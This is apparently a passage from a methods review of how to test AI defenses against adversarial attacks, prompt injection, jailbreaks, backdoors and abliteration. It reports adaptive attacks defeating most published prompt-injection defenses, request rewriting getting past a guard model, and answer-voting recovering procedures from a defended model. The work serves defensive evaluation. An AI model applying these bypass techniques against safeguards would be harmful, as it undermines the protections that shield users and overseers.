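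However, AutoAttack can fail badly on unusual designs. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small image-cleaning network in front of an existing classifier and trained only the new part, for at most one pass through the data. The combined networks resisted gradient attacks across three image collections and several architectures, "without a single failure case". But their gradients were only masked, and adapted attacks could break the networks almost completely. An evaluator who tested all of them with gradient attacks would still have had what looked like strong evidence for a general method.

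AutoAttack's output-only attack partly overcame this, but no longer did once the team built systems that choose at random among three such networks. The most resistant version, built on adversarially trained classifiers, kept 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but only 18.2% under an adapted attack. RobustBench doesn't accept randomized models, but researchers can run AutoAttack on them privately, and Boytsov and colleagues found AutoAttack's warning about randomness easy to miss.

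### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

AutoAttack also greatly overestimated the robustness of *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), one of the broken defenses described earlier. This defense trains a network to classify several noisy, lower-resolution copies of an image at once and combines the predictions from its intermediate layers. The paper reported 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack without adversarial training, comparable to the top three networks on RobustBench.

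In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), a team that included Carlini and Tramèr re-evaluated the defense. They measured 62% accuracy under AutoAttack, and their adapted attack appeared to reduce it to almost zero. But the attack code had a bug, which Fort found while trying to reproduce the result.

Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds. In each round, the code limited the change to 8/255, but measured it from the image at the start of that round instead of from the original. The changes therefore accumulated, reaching about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four, and could in principle reach 160/255. One attacked image had changed by 83/255, a plainly visible change.

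The team acknowledged the mistake. With the limit enforced, the adapted attack left the defense with 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The original claim of 72% was still far too high, but the first re-evaluation had made the defense look worse than it was. The same bug could have led researchers to abandon a defense that worked.

Fort caught the error by writing a separate version of the attack that tracked the total change. A simpler precaution is to compare each successful attack image with its original after the attack finishes, using code that shares nothing with the attack.

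Fort also tested a stronger version of the defense on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, using an attack that stayed within the limit. The preliminary accuracy was more than 20%, compared with the 48% originally claimed. Because Fort invented the defense, independent attackers might well get the accuracy lower.

### Planting a weakness to test the attack

If an attack finds no weakness in a network, either the network has none within the threat model or the attack is too weak to find one. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes an "active test" to help distinguish the two. The evaluator builds a copy of the defended network that certainly has a weakness, then checks whether the attack finds it.

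For each test image, the evaluator makes many randomly altered versions, most of them well inside the permitted limit and one or more exactly at it. The evaluator copies the network and replaces only the copy's last layer, training the new layer to separate these two groups. Once the new layer separates them perfectly, any version at the limit is a successful attack on the copy, because the change is permitted and the copy labels that version differently from the original image. The evaluator then runs the original attack on the copy and records how often it succeeds.

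Zimmermann and colleagues required an attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. They also tried random changes, because if those succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to reveal anything.

Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed the test. One attack found the planted weakness in only 4% of cases because a coding error let parts of the network change during the attack. After the team fixed the error and gave the attack more steps, it found the weakness every time, and the defense's accuracy under attack fell from 60% to 1% or less. In the re-evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the original evaluation's attack passed the same kind of test only 60% of the time.

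An attack can pass the test and still be inadequate. In one flawed evaluation that passed, the attack tried to change the network's label even when that label was wrong, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test couldn't detect this flaw because the copy makes no mistakes on unaltered images. Conversely, improved attacks greatly reduced the accuracy of four defenses but still failed the test, so even stronger attacks on those defenses may exist.

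This method suits studies of many models because an evaluator can apply it to each one without designing a new attack. It identifies the networks where a low attack success rate means very little. The published version works for classifiers with a standard final layer, but other designs need their own versions. For language models, the attack's success rate on the undefended model gives at least a rough check.

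### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of language-model defenses under adaptive attack in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked twelve published defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve.

They tested seven of the twelve defenses on four models each: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Meta SecAlign 70B. The last is a version of the Llama model fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, so it counts as an eighth defense, tested on one model. The paper doesn't name the models protected by the other four defenses.

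One of those four is Zhou and colleagues' protective string, which had helped all five models they tested resist the rewording attack. Nasr and colleagues got past it in 98% of cases. Testing the string on a sixth model with the original attacks would probably not have revealed this weakness.

For the seven defenses tested on four models, the paper also gives results for a fixed attack from the AgentDojo benchmark. The table shows averages over the four models, on 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The adaptive attack was an automated search with up to 800 attempts per pair. The last two columns give Δ in percentage points, calculated from the paper's results.

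| Defense | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Range for adaptive attack | Δ, fixed | Δ, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 92.8% | 75–100% | | |
| Spotlighting: marks the trusted text | 14.3% | 86.0% | 47–99% | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Prompt Sandwiching: repeats the user's request | 12.5% | 90.8% | 69–100% | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Protect AI: filter | 13.0% | 89.8% | 81–94% | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| PromptGuard: filter | 16.3% | 90.8% | 75–99% | 1.2 | 2.0 |
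| Model Armor: filter | 16.3% | 77.5% | 56–90% | 1.2 | 15.3 |
| PIGuard: filter | 0.3% | 61.3% | 49–71% | 17.2 | 31.5 |
| MELON: runs the agent a second time and compares its actions | 5.8% | 84.8% | 71–95% | 11.7 | 8.0 |

The fixed attack made every defended model look much safer than it was, but it didn't always exaggerate the benefit of the defense. Model Armor appeared to do almost nothing against the fixed attack, but it lowered the adaptive attack's success rate by 15 percentage points. The fixed attack seldom worked even on undefended models, so the defenses had little to prevent. On GPT-5 Mini, it never succeeded, with or without a defense, while the adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time on the undefended model.

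PIGuard was the most effective of the seven, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed from an average of 69% to 40%.

Strong attacks don't remove the need to test several models. Spotlighting lowered the adaptive attack's success rate by 28 points on GPT-5 Mini but made almost no difference on the other three models. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because the search ran only once per combination and its results vary from run to run. Even so, a team that had attacked only Gemini would have had no sign that Spotlighting might help another model.

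When the attacker knew the defense, the search's success rate against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B rose from 76% to 95%.

The team also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants and the search both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favors the participants, because many people attacked each combination separately and the search had a single run. Still, even the adaptive search missed many weaknesses that people found.

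The competition is less useful for measuring Δ. On five of the six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard than without it. PromptGuard only blocks inputs, so it can't have helped the attackers. The difference probably reflects who took part in each challenge and how often successful participants submitted variations of the same attack.

An automated search eases the trade-off between stronger attacks and more models because it uses feedback from each defended system to adapt its attack. Nasr and colleagues could therefore run the same program on 32 combinations of model and defense, including models with no defense. *AutoDojo* (2026) offers a reusable benchmark of this kind and applies it to ten defenses. Five of them kept a fixed attack's success rate close to zero on an agent that used GPT-4o mini, but the adaptive attack did substantially better against four of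 those five.

The exception was Progent, which checks the agent's actions against explicit rules. Nasr and colleagues left out a related group of defenses, including CaMeL, because their design guarantees that attacks will fail in most test cases. However, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) still treats as an open question whether rule-based monitors can withstand strong attacks designed to defeat them.

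### One guard model and two kinds of attack

Even an attack that is well adapted to a defense can miss weaknesses that another kind of attack would find. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards with two types of automated attack. One recombined sentences from a fixed list and tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per harmful request. The other used a language model to rewrite the request and tried a median of 24.

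The table shows results for three of the safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older open model, with 300 attempts each. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the share of attempts in which at least one of the two attacks succeeded.

| Safeguard | Recombining sentences | Rewriting the request | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 76% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 76% |
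| Voting over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% | 69% |
| Guard model that classifies prompts and answers | 3% | 19% | 21% |

Tested against only the first attack, the guard model looked almost perfect. The second attack succeeded against it six times as often with a thirtieth of the budget, so greater effort can't explain its success. The guard's benefit against the second attack was only about 3 points, which could be chance, because 78% of attempts failed even with no safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% failed with the guard.

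An attacker can use both methods, and the last column best indicates what such an attacker would achieve. In that column, the guard lowered the success rate by 55 points, compared with 71 points against the first attack alone. The system prompt made no difference, even though it had cut the second attack's success rate by two-thirds.

Testing more models would probably not have exposed the guard's weakness. When the team repeated the first attack on Llama 2, the guard blocked 96% of the attack prompts, the same share as on Vicuna. When a filter works separately from the model it protects, testing a second kind of attack can be more informative than testing a second model.

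The study also shows why some of the effort should go into attacking the complete system. Alotaibi and Ahmed first attacked six safeguards separately, leaving out the guard model, and 47% of attempts succeeded against all six. When they attacked the six together, 57% succeeded, so the combination was weaker than the separate tests suggested. All seven safeguards together also refused more harmless requests than expected, 83% rather than the 60% that at least one safeguard had refused on its own.

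### Two-stage designs

An evaluator can get some of the benefits of both approaches by running a standard attack on many models and an adaptive attack on a few of them. The first stage finds models on which the defense fails even against a simple attack, so they don't need to be tested with a stronger one. It is also a good time to measure over-refusal and lost capability, since neither measurement requires a strong attack. The second stage tests whether the defense withstands an adaptive attack on models where it seemed to work in the first.

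For image classifiers, AutoAttack and RobustBench provide the first stage, and re-evaluations like that of Ensemble Everything Everywhere provide the second. *Auto-ART* (2026) adds a screening step that is about 30 times faster than the full test. On ten networks from RobustBench, its rankings had a correlation of 0.82 with AutoAttack's (Kendall's τ), so about 91% of pairs were in the same order. This makes it useful for deciding which networks to test with AutoAttack, but not for predicting how a network will fare against an adaptive attack, because the comparison didn't include any.

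It can be impossible to predict how well a defense will resist an adaptive attack from how well it resists a fixed one. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the fixed attack's success rates against PIGuard were 0%, 0%, 1% and 0% on the four models, while the adaptive attack's were 71%, 49%, 61% and 64%. An evaluator who ran the fixed attack against PIGuard on another hundred models would still have had to rely on the four adaptive results to estimate its real protection.

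An evaluator who chooses models at random can use a few adaptive results to estimate how often the defense fails across the larger group. If an adapted attack breaks the defense on all three randomly chosen models, the defense fails on at least 37% of the group, at 95% confidence (0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.37). If the evaluator tests five models and the attack breaks the defense on all of them, the lower bound rises to 55%.

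The evaluator can also replay the successful attacks on the remaining models, which takes little more effort than running a stock attack. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) compares a fixed attack, an attack adapted over up to ten rounds, and an attack adapted on another agent and reused without changes. A reused attack that works reveals a weakness in the new model, but one that fails doesn't show that the model is safe, because an attack adapted to that model might still succeed.

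The second stage should include more than one kind of attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) runs six adaptive attacks on a subset of its test cases and reports the highest success rate for each defense. The highest rate is more relevant than the average because an attacker can keep using whichever method works best. But even the highest rate can be too low. Against the guard model, the better of the two attacks succeeded in 19% of cases, but at least one attack succeeded in 21%.

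## Choosing the models and reporting the results for a general claim

Researchers who want to claim that a defense works on a class of models should define the class first, choose varied models from it, and set some model families aside until the defense is finished. They should report the result for every model they tried, because an average can hide failures on individual models.

### From the claim to a list of models

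A definition of the class is useful if readers can tell whether their own model belongs to it. "Language models" is too vague for this, but "open-weight chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that already refuse most plainly harmful requests" is specific enough. Researchers can use that definition to choose models to test, and the developer of a much larger model can see that the result may not apply.

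The models should differ in whatever might change the effect of the defense, mainly family, size and training data. Family usually matters most, because several related models provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones. Within a family, it makes sense to test one model near each end of the size range, since predicting the effect between two tested sizes is safer than predicting it beyond them. Few developers publish their training data, so researchers vary the data by choosing models from different developers.

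If the defense involves training, the team also needs several seeds for at least some of the models. Suppose the team has access to eight model families and wants to test a fine-tuning defense. It could develop the defense on three families and reserve the other five for the final test, using a small and a large model from each. Each of these ten models needs one fine-tuning run with the defense and one without, which makes 20 runs. Repeating both runs with two more seeds for two of the models adds eight, for a total of 28.

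### Tuning on some models and testing on others

A team that tries many versions of a defense and keeps the best one will overestimate its benefit if it measures that benefit on the models it used to choose it. Suppose a team tries 20 safety prompts on four models. Each prompt lowers the attack success rate by an average of 10 points over the whole class of models, but the prompts' averages on these four models vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 5. The best of the 20 prompts will then appear to lower the rate by about 19 points, but will lower it by only 10 on average on new models.

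The winning prompt may suit those four models in particular, so the team has to test it on new models. These should preferably come from new families, since a prompt that suits one Llama model may well suit another. The development set can be small. In the experiment by Helm and colleagues, three well-chosen models did nearly as well as 23.

When a defense adjusts to each model, the team should fix the adjustment procedure in advance and run all of it on the test models. In *HARC*, for example, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model so that its internal signals for recognizing harm and for refusing become active together. They use a formula to choose which layers to train based on the model's activations. The formula selected layers 25 to 28 in Llama-3.1-8B and 21 to 24 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

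Rival defenses also need to be tuned for each model. Chua and colleagues compared HARC with Circuit Breakers, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. They found that the settings for Llama trained Qwen too little, so they raised the number of training steps from 150 to 500 and the number of examples per step from 16 to 64. Even then, Circuit Breakers lowered the average harmfulness of Qwen's answers only from 63 to 51 on a 100-point scale, compared with a fall from 43 to 12 on Llama. Readers can't tell whether Circuit Breakers works poorly on Qwen or still needed better settings.

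The same experiments show that a choice made on one model can be wrong for another. Chua and colleagues tried adding a second round of training, on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, after HARC. This lowered the harmfulness score on Llama from 9 to 2 but raised it on Qwen from 13 to 26. A team that tested only on Llama would have kept the second round, doubling the score on Qwen.

### Benchmarks that cover many models

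*HarmBench* (2024) was an early attempt to test many language models under the same conditions. It covers 18 automated attack methods and 33 language models and defenses. Its creators found that earlier evaluations lacked a broad range of harmful requests, comparable results and reliable scoring, and they wanted to provide all three. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), the benchmark sorts requests by subject, such as cybercrime or misinformation, and scores the answers with a classifier trained to match human judgments.

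Such a grid measures the effect of a defense only where it also includes the same model without that defense.

Later researchers have used many different benchmarks. Chua and colleagues took their harmful requests from JailbreakBench. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested another training defense with prompts from WildJailbreak, StrongReject and WildChat. Attack success rates from the two papers therefore can't be compared, even when both are for Qwen models. Newer benchmarks such as AutoDojo adapt the attack to each defense, which a fixed set of prompts can't do.

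The TrojAI program goes furthest in treating models as a sample. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started it in 2020 to develop detectors for trojans, also called backdoors. A model with a trojan behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. The detector receives a trained model and has to determine whether it contains a trojan, so each model is a single test item. If a detector is right about 90 of 100 models, its estimated accuracy is 90%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. The evaluators hid their test data from the teams, and NIST ran a public leaderboard.

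*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detecting trojans. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when reference models were available for comparison, but it was much less effective on large, complex architectures, where the traces of a trojan were too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion, which works backward to find the trigger, needs far more computation. It was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew larger. Someone who compared the two only on small networks could have chosen the wrong one for large networks.

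Changing the type of model caused even more trouble. Techniques that worked on image classifiers often failed on language models, and adapting them took the teams a lot of work even when the basic idea stayed the same. A detector's accuracy on a thousand image classifiers would therefore be weak evidence about its accuracy on language models.

TrojAI also revealed a problem with labeling models as clean. Ordinary training can produce "natural trojans", as when a network learns to recognize cows by the grass around them, and attackers may be able to exploit these as they would a planted trigger. A detector that flags a model labeled clean may therefore have found a real weakness, even though the evaluator counts the flag as an error.

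### Criteria fixed in advance

A team that sees its results before defining success can move the threshold, drop a model with unfavorable results or emphasize a different measure. Russinovich (2026) avoided much of this in *Fool's Gold* by registering his criteria before making the measurements they applied to, though he later amended some of the rules and dated the changes.

Fool's Gold is a defense for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A quick edit to the weights, called abliteration, can remove a model's refusals. Fool's Gold trains the model so that, after such an edit, many of its answers to dangerous requests sound confident but contain a serious error. Because the errors are unmarked, this is meant to make the model of little use to someone who would have to spend time and money acting on its answers.

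To pass, a defended model had to refuse at least 85% of dangerous requests before the attack, remain almost as helpful on harmless ones, and lose no more than two points on a math test. After the attack, it had to give fatally flawed answers, with procedures that would fail as written, to at least 40% of new dangerous requests. Russinovich checked that each attack had removed the refusals before looking at the effect of the defense. If an attack had not removed them, he looked for a stronger one instead of crediting the defense.

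In the table, the effect is the rise in the share of flawed answers, in percentage points.

| Model | Flawed answers without the defense | Flawed answers with the defense | Effect | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.6% | 20.2% | 6.6 | No |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0% | 50.8% | 37.8 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.9% | 65.4% | 58.5 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8% | 51.1% | 41.2 | Yes |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6% | 89.9% | 71.3 | Yes |
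| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2% | 72.6% | 27.4 | Yes |
| gemma-4-31B | 1.8% | 85.7% | 83.9 | Yes |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6.4% | 61.7% | 55.3 | Yes |

Russinovich reports the failure of Qwen3.5-9B separately and leaves it out of the ranges for the models that passed. Including it matters for a general claim. The average effect is 54 points over the seven successes but 48 over all eight models. If the eight models were independent random choices, one failure would mean the defense could fail on up to 47% of similar models, at 95% confidence. With seven successes and no failures, that limit would be 35%. But four of the eight belong to one family, so the real uncertainty is larger.

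Qwen3.8-27B provides the cleanest test because it came out after Russinovich had fixed the training recipe and the test prompts. The effect on this model was 41 points, close to the 38 for Qwen3.5-27B, its predecessor of the same size. This suggests that he had not fitted the recipe too closely to the earlier models, though it is little evidence about new model families.

The 40% threshold applies to the level of flawed answers, and gpt-oss-20b already exceeded it without the defense. Russinovich notes that the change in that level is more informative than the level itself for this model. Requiring a minimum change, set in advance, would have avoided this problem for every model. Two of the seven models also passed the criterion for harmless requests so narrowly that they could have done so by chance.

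A model that passed the criteria could still be vulnerable to a patient attacker. Russinovich tested an attack that collects 64 answers to the same request and takes the most common value for each critical detail. The attack reconstructed a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the tested requests on Qwen3-14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B.

### Which training runs to repeat

Chua and colleagues trained HARC with three seeds and found little variation in the results, but they ran each rival method only once. On Llama, HARC had a harmfulness score of 9.2 and Circuit Breakers had 12.0. If Circuit Breakers varies by three or four points between seeds, as a related defense did in tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, another run could easily have reversed the order. On Qwen, the gap was 38 points, far more than seed variation of that size could explain.

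Dividing the runs evenly would have been more informative. If a single run of either method has a standard deviation of s, three runs of one and one of the other give a standard error of 1.15s for the difference between their means. Two runs of each reduce that to s and also show whether the rival method is unstable.

Liu and colleagues repeated their comparison of two training methods over three seeds, but only on their smallest model, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Their defense, DeShortcut-Align, is meant for models that have learned to refuse partly because of the formatting markers around a prompt, and so refuse less often when an attacker removes the markers. Removing them lowered the share of attacks that the model resisted by 23.8 percentage points after ordinary safety fine-tuning and by 11.9 points after DeShortcut-Align. The standard deviations over the three seeds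 were 2.4 and 1.0 points, so the improvement on this model is clear.

There are no such estimates for the larger models. If their results vary as much as the small model's, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √(2.4² + 1.0²), or about 2.6 points. The fine-tuned version of the defense improved the result by 9.3 points on a 7-billion-parameter model, 3.6 on a 14-billion one and 2.9 on a 4-billion one. Only the 9.3-point gain is clearly larger than the noise. Liu and colleagues also trained a version with reinforcement learning, which was better at reducing unnecessary refusals, but they didn't repeat its training with other seeds at any size. Reinforcement learning could be more or less stable than fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning seeds can't reliably show how much its results vary.

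### When every model needs its own pretraining run

Repeating a short round of fine-tuning takes little compute, but a defense that changes the pretraining data requires training a new model from scratch each time. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested such a defense by removing documents related to biological threats from the training data, so that an open-weight model would lack the knowledge even if someone removed its refusals. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about biological threats, more than ten times as many as models with earlier defenses added after pretraining could resist.

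The team released 18 models that differ in the filter, the stage at which it was applied and the added defenses. All have the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters. Six are fully trained with different filtering, four are checkpoints from before the last stage of training, six have extra defenses added afterward, and two were trained on deliberately false biology documents. The 18 appear to come from only four pretraining runs, one without a filter and three with filters of different strengths. The list includes no run repeated with another seed.

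One complete run took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 chips, and the compute contract for all the pretraining came to $476,000. At that price, the team understandably tried different filters instead of repeating one.

The main comparison is between the unfiltered model and four filtered ones. On two tests of the unwanted biology knowledge, the unfiltered model averaged 39.7%, while the filtered ones scored between 29.9% and 31.0%. The reductions are all close to 9 points, which is good evidence that the exact filter matters little. But they are all measured against the same unfiltered model, so if it happened to learn more biology than a typical unfiltered run, all four reductions are too large.

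A second unfiltered run would have been the most useful addition. The four filtered models seem to share two pretraining runs, so the comparison is between two filtered runs and one unfiltered run. If each run's result has variance s², the difference between the filtered average and the unfiltered result has variance s²(1/2 + 1), or 1.5s². A third filtered run would reduce this to about 1.33s², and a second unfiltered run would reduce it to s².

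Even with more runs, the result would cover only one kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues point out that filtering out toxic text has not reliably made models more robust. They suspect filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. A general claim should therefore specify the type of harm as well as the type of model.

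### Small models as stand-ins

Small models take less computation to train, so researchers can repeat training with many seeds, but the results are useful for a claim about large models only if the effect changes predictably with size. Howe and colleagues found a fairly regular pattern for adversarial training of text classifiers. Large and small models benefited about proportionally, so a large model that was more robust at the start kept its advantage but didn't increase it. Larger models reached the same robustness in fewer rounds of training but used more computation.

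If effects are proportional, results on a small model can predict the percentage reduction on a large model but not the reduction in points. For example, if a defense lowers the attack success rate from 80% to 20% on a small model, it should lower a large model's rate from 40% to about 10%, a drop of 30 points instead of 60.

The HARC results fit this pattern fairly well. Chua and colleagues applied the same method to models about ten times larger without retuning it:

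| Model | Harmfulness score, without → with HARC | Reduction in points | Proportional reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0 → 9.2 | 33.8 | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61.8 → 6.4 | 55.4 | 90% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.2 → 13.3 | 49.9 | 79% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 52.3 → 14.8 | 37.5 | 72% |

Measured in points, the benefit grew with model size on Llama and shrank on Qwen. The proportional reductions were much closer together, so the small models would have been a reasonable guide to the large ones.

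Fool's Gold is a counterexample. Within the Qwen3.5 family, its effect was 7 points at 9 billion parameters, 38 at 27 billion and 59 at 122 billion. A team that had used the 9-billion-parameter model as a stand-in would probably have given up on the defense. Size can't be the only cause, because the effect was larger on Qwen3-14B than on the 122-billion-parameter model. Russinovich also warns that the three Qwen3.5 models received different amounts of defensive training and that he didn't use the same attack on all of them.

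Robustness without an added defense can also vary irregularly with model size. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, that score the quality of answers. One attack, which inserts sentences into the text, succeeded more often on larger models. But across all the attacks, the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, so extrapolating from the two smaller models would have wrongly predicted that the largest was even more robust.

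A sensible compromise is to run several seeds on small models, test at least three sizes to see whether the effect follows a trend, and include a few models as large as the largest the claim covers. If the large models don't fit the trend, the claim should cover only the sizes tested.

### What to report

The most useful result is a table showing each model's attack success rate with and without the defense. Readers can then calculate the effect in percentage points or as a proportion, find the worst case and look for models similar to their own. A headline figure alone can mislead. Liu and colleagues state in their abstract that DeShortcut-Align reduces the loss of robustness from missing formatting markers "by up to 72%". The fine-tuned version achieved that reduction on the 7-billion-parameter model, but the reductions on the other two models in the main comparison were 47% and 18%.

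Each row should also include over-refusal. In the comparison by Chua and colleagues, a rival method, RepBend, lowered Qwen's harmfulness score from 63 to 2, by far the best result on that model. But it also made Qwen refuse every harmless request in both over-refusal tests. Such a case could be easy to miss in an average over several models, because one unusable model would change the average only slightly.

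Researchers should list the models they excluded, why they excluded them, and whether they decided before seeing the results. If a team drops four of twelve models because training went wrong and the defense works on the other eight, the success rate is 8 in 12 for anyone who has to train the defense. Some exclusions are reasonable but still narrow the claim. Russinovich, for example, defended only models from which abliteration could extract harmful content in the first place. Researchers should also state which models they used for tuning and how many seeds they ran for each method, including competing methods.

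The wording of the claim should then match the table. "Fool's Gold protects open-weight models against the removal of their safeguards" is too broad. A version that fits the evidence is:

On eight open-weight models from five families, Fool's Gold raised the share of seriously flawed answers after abliteration by 7 to 84 percentage points (48 on average). It met its preset criteria on seven models and failed on Qwen3.5-9B. An attacker who combined 64 answers to each request could still reconstruct a usable procedure for 8% to 63% of requests on the three passing models where this test was valid, and for at least two-thirds on Qwen3.5-9B.

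Russinovich's abstract comes close to this. It gives the number of models that passed and warns that repeated sampling can recover correct answers. But its range of 27 to 84 points covers only the seven successes, so readers have to look up the eighth model in the results to see how little the defense might help.
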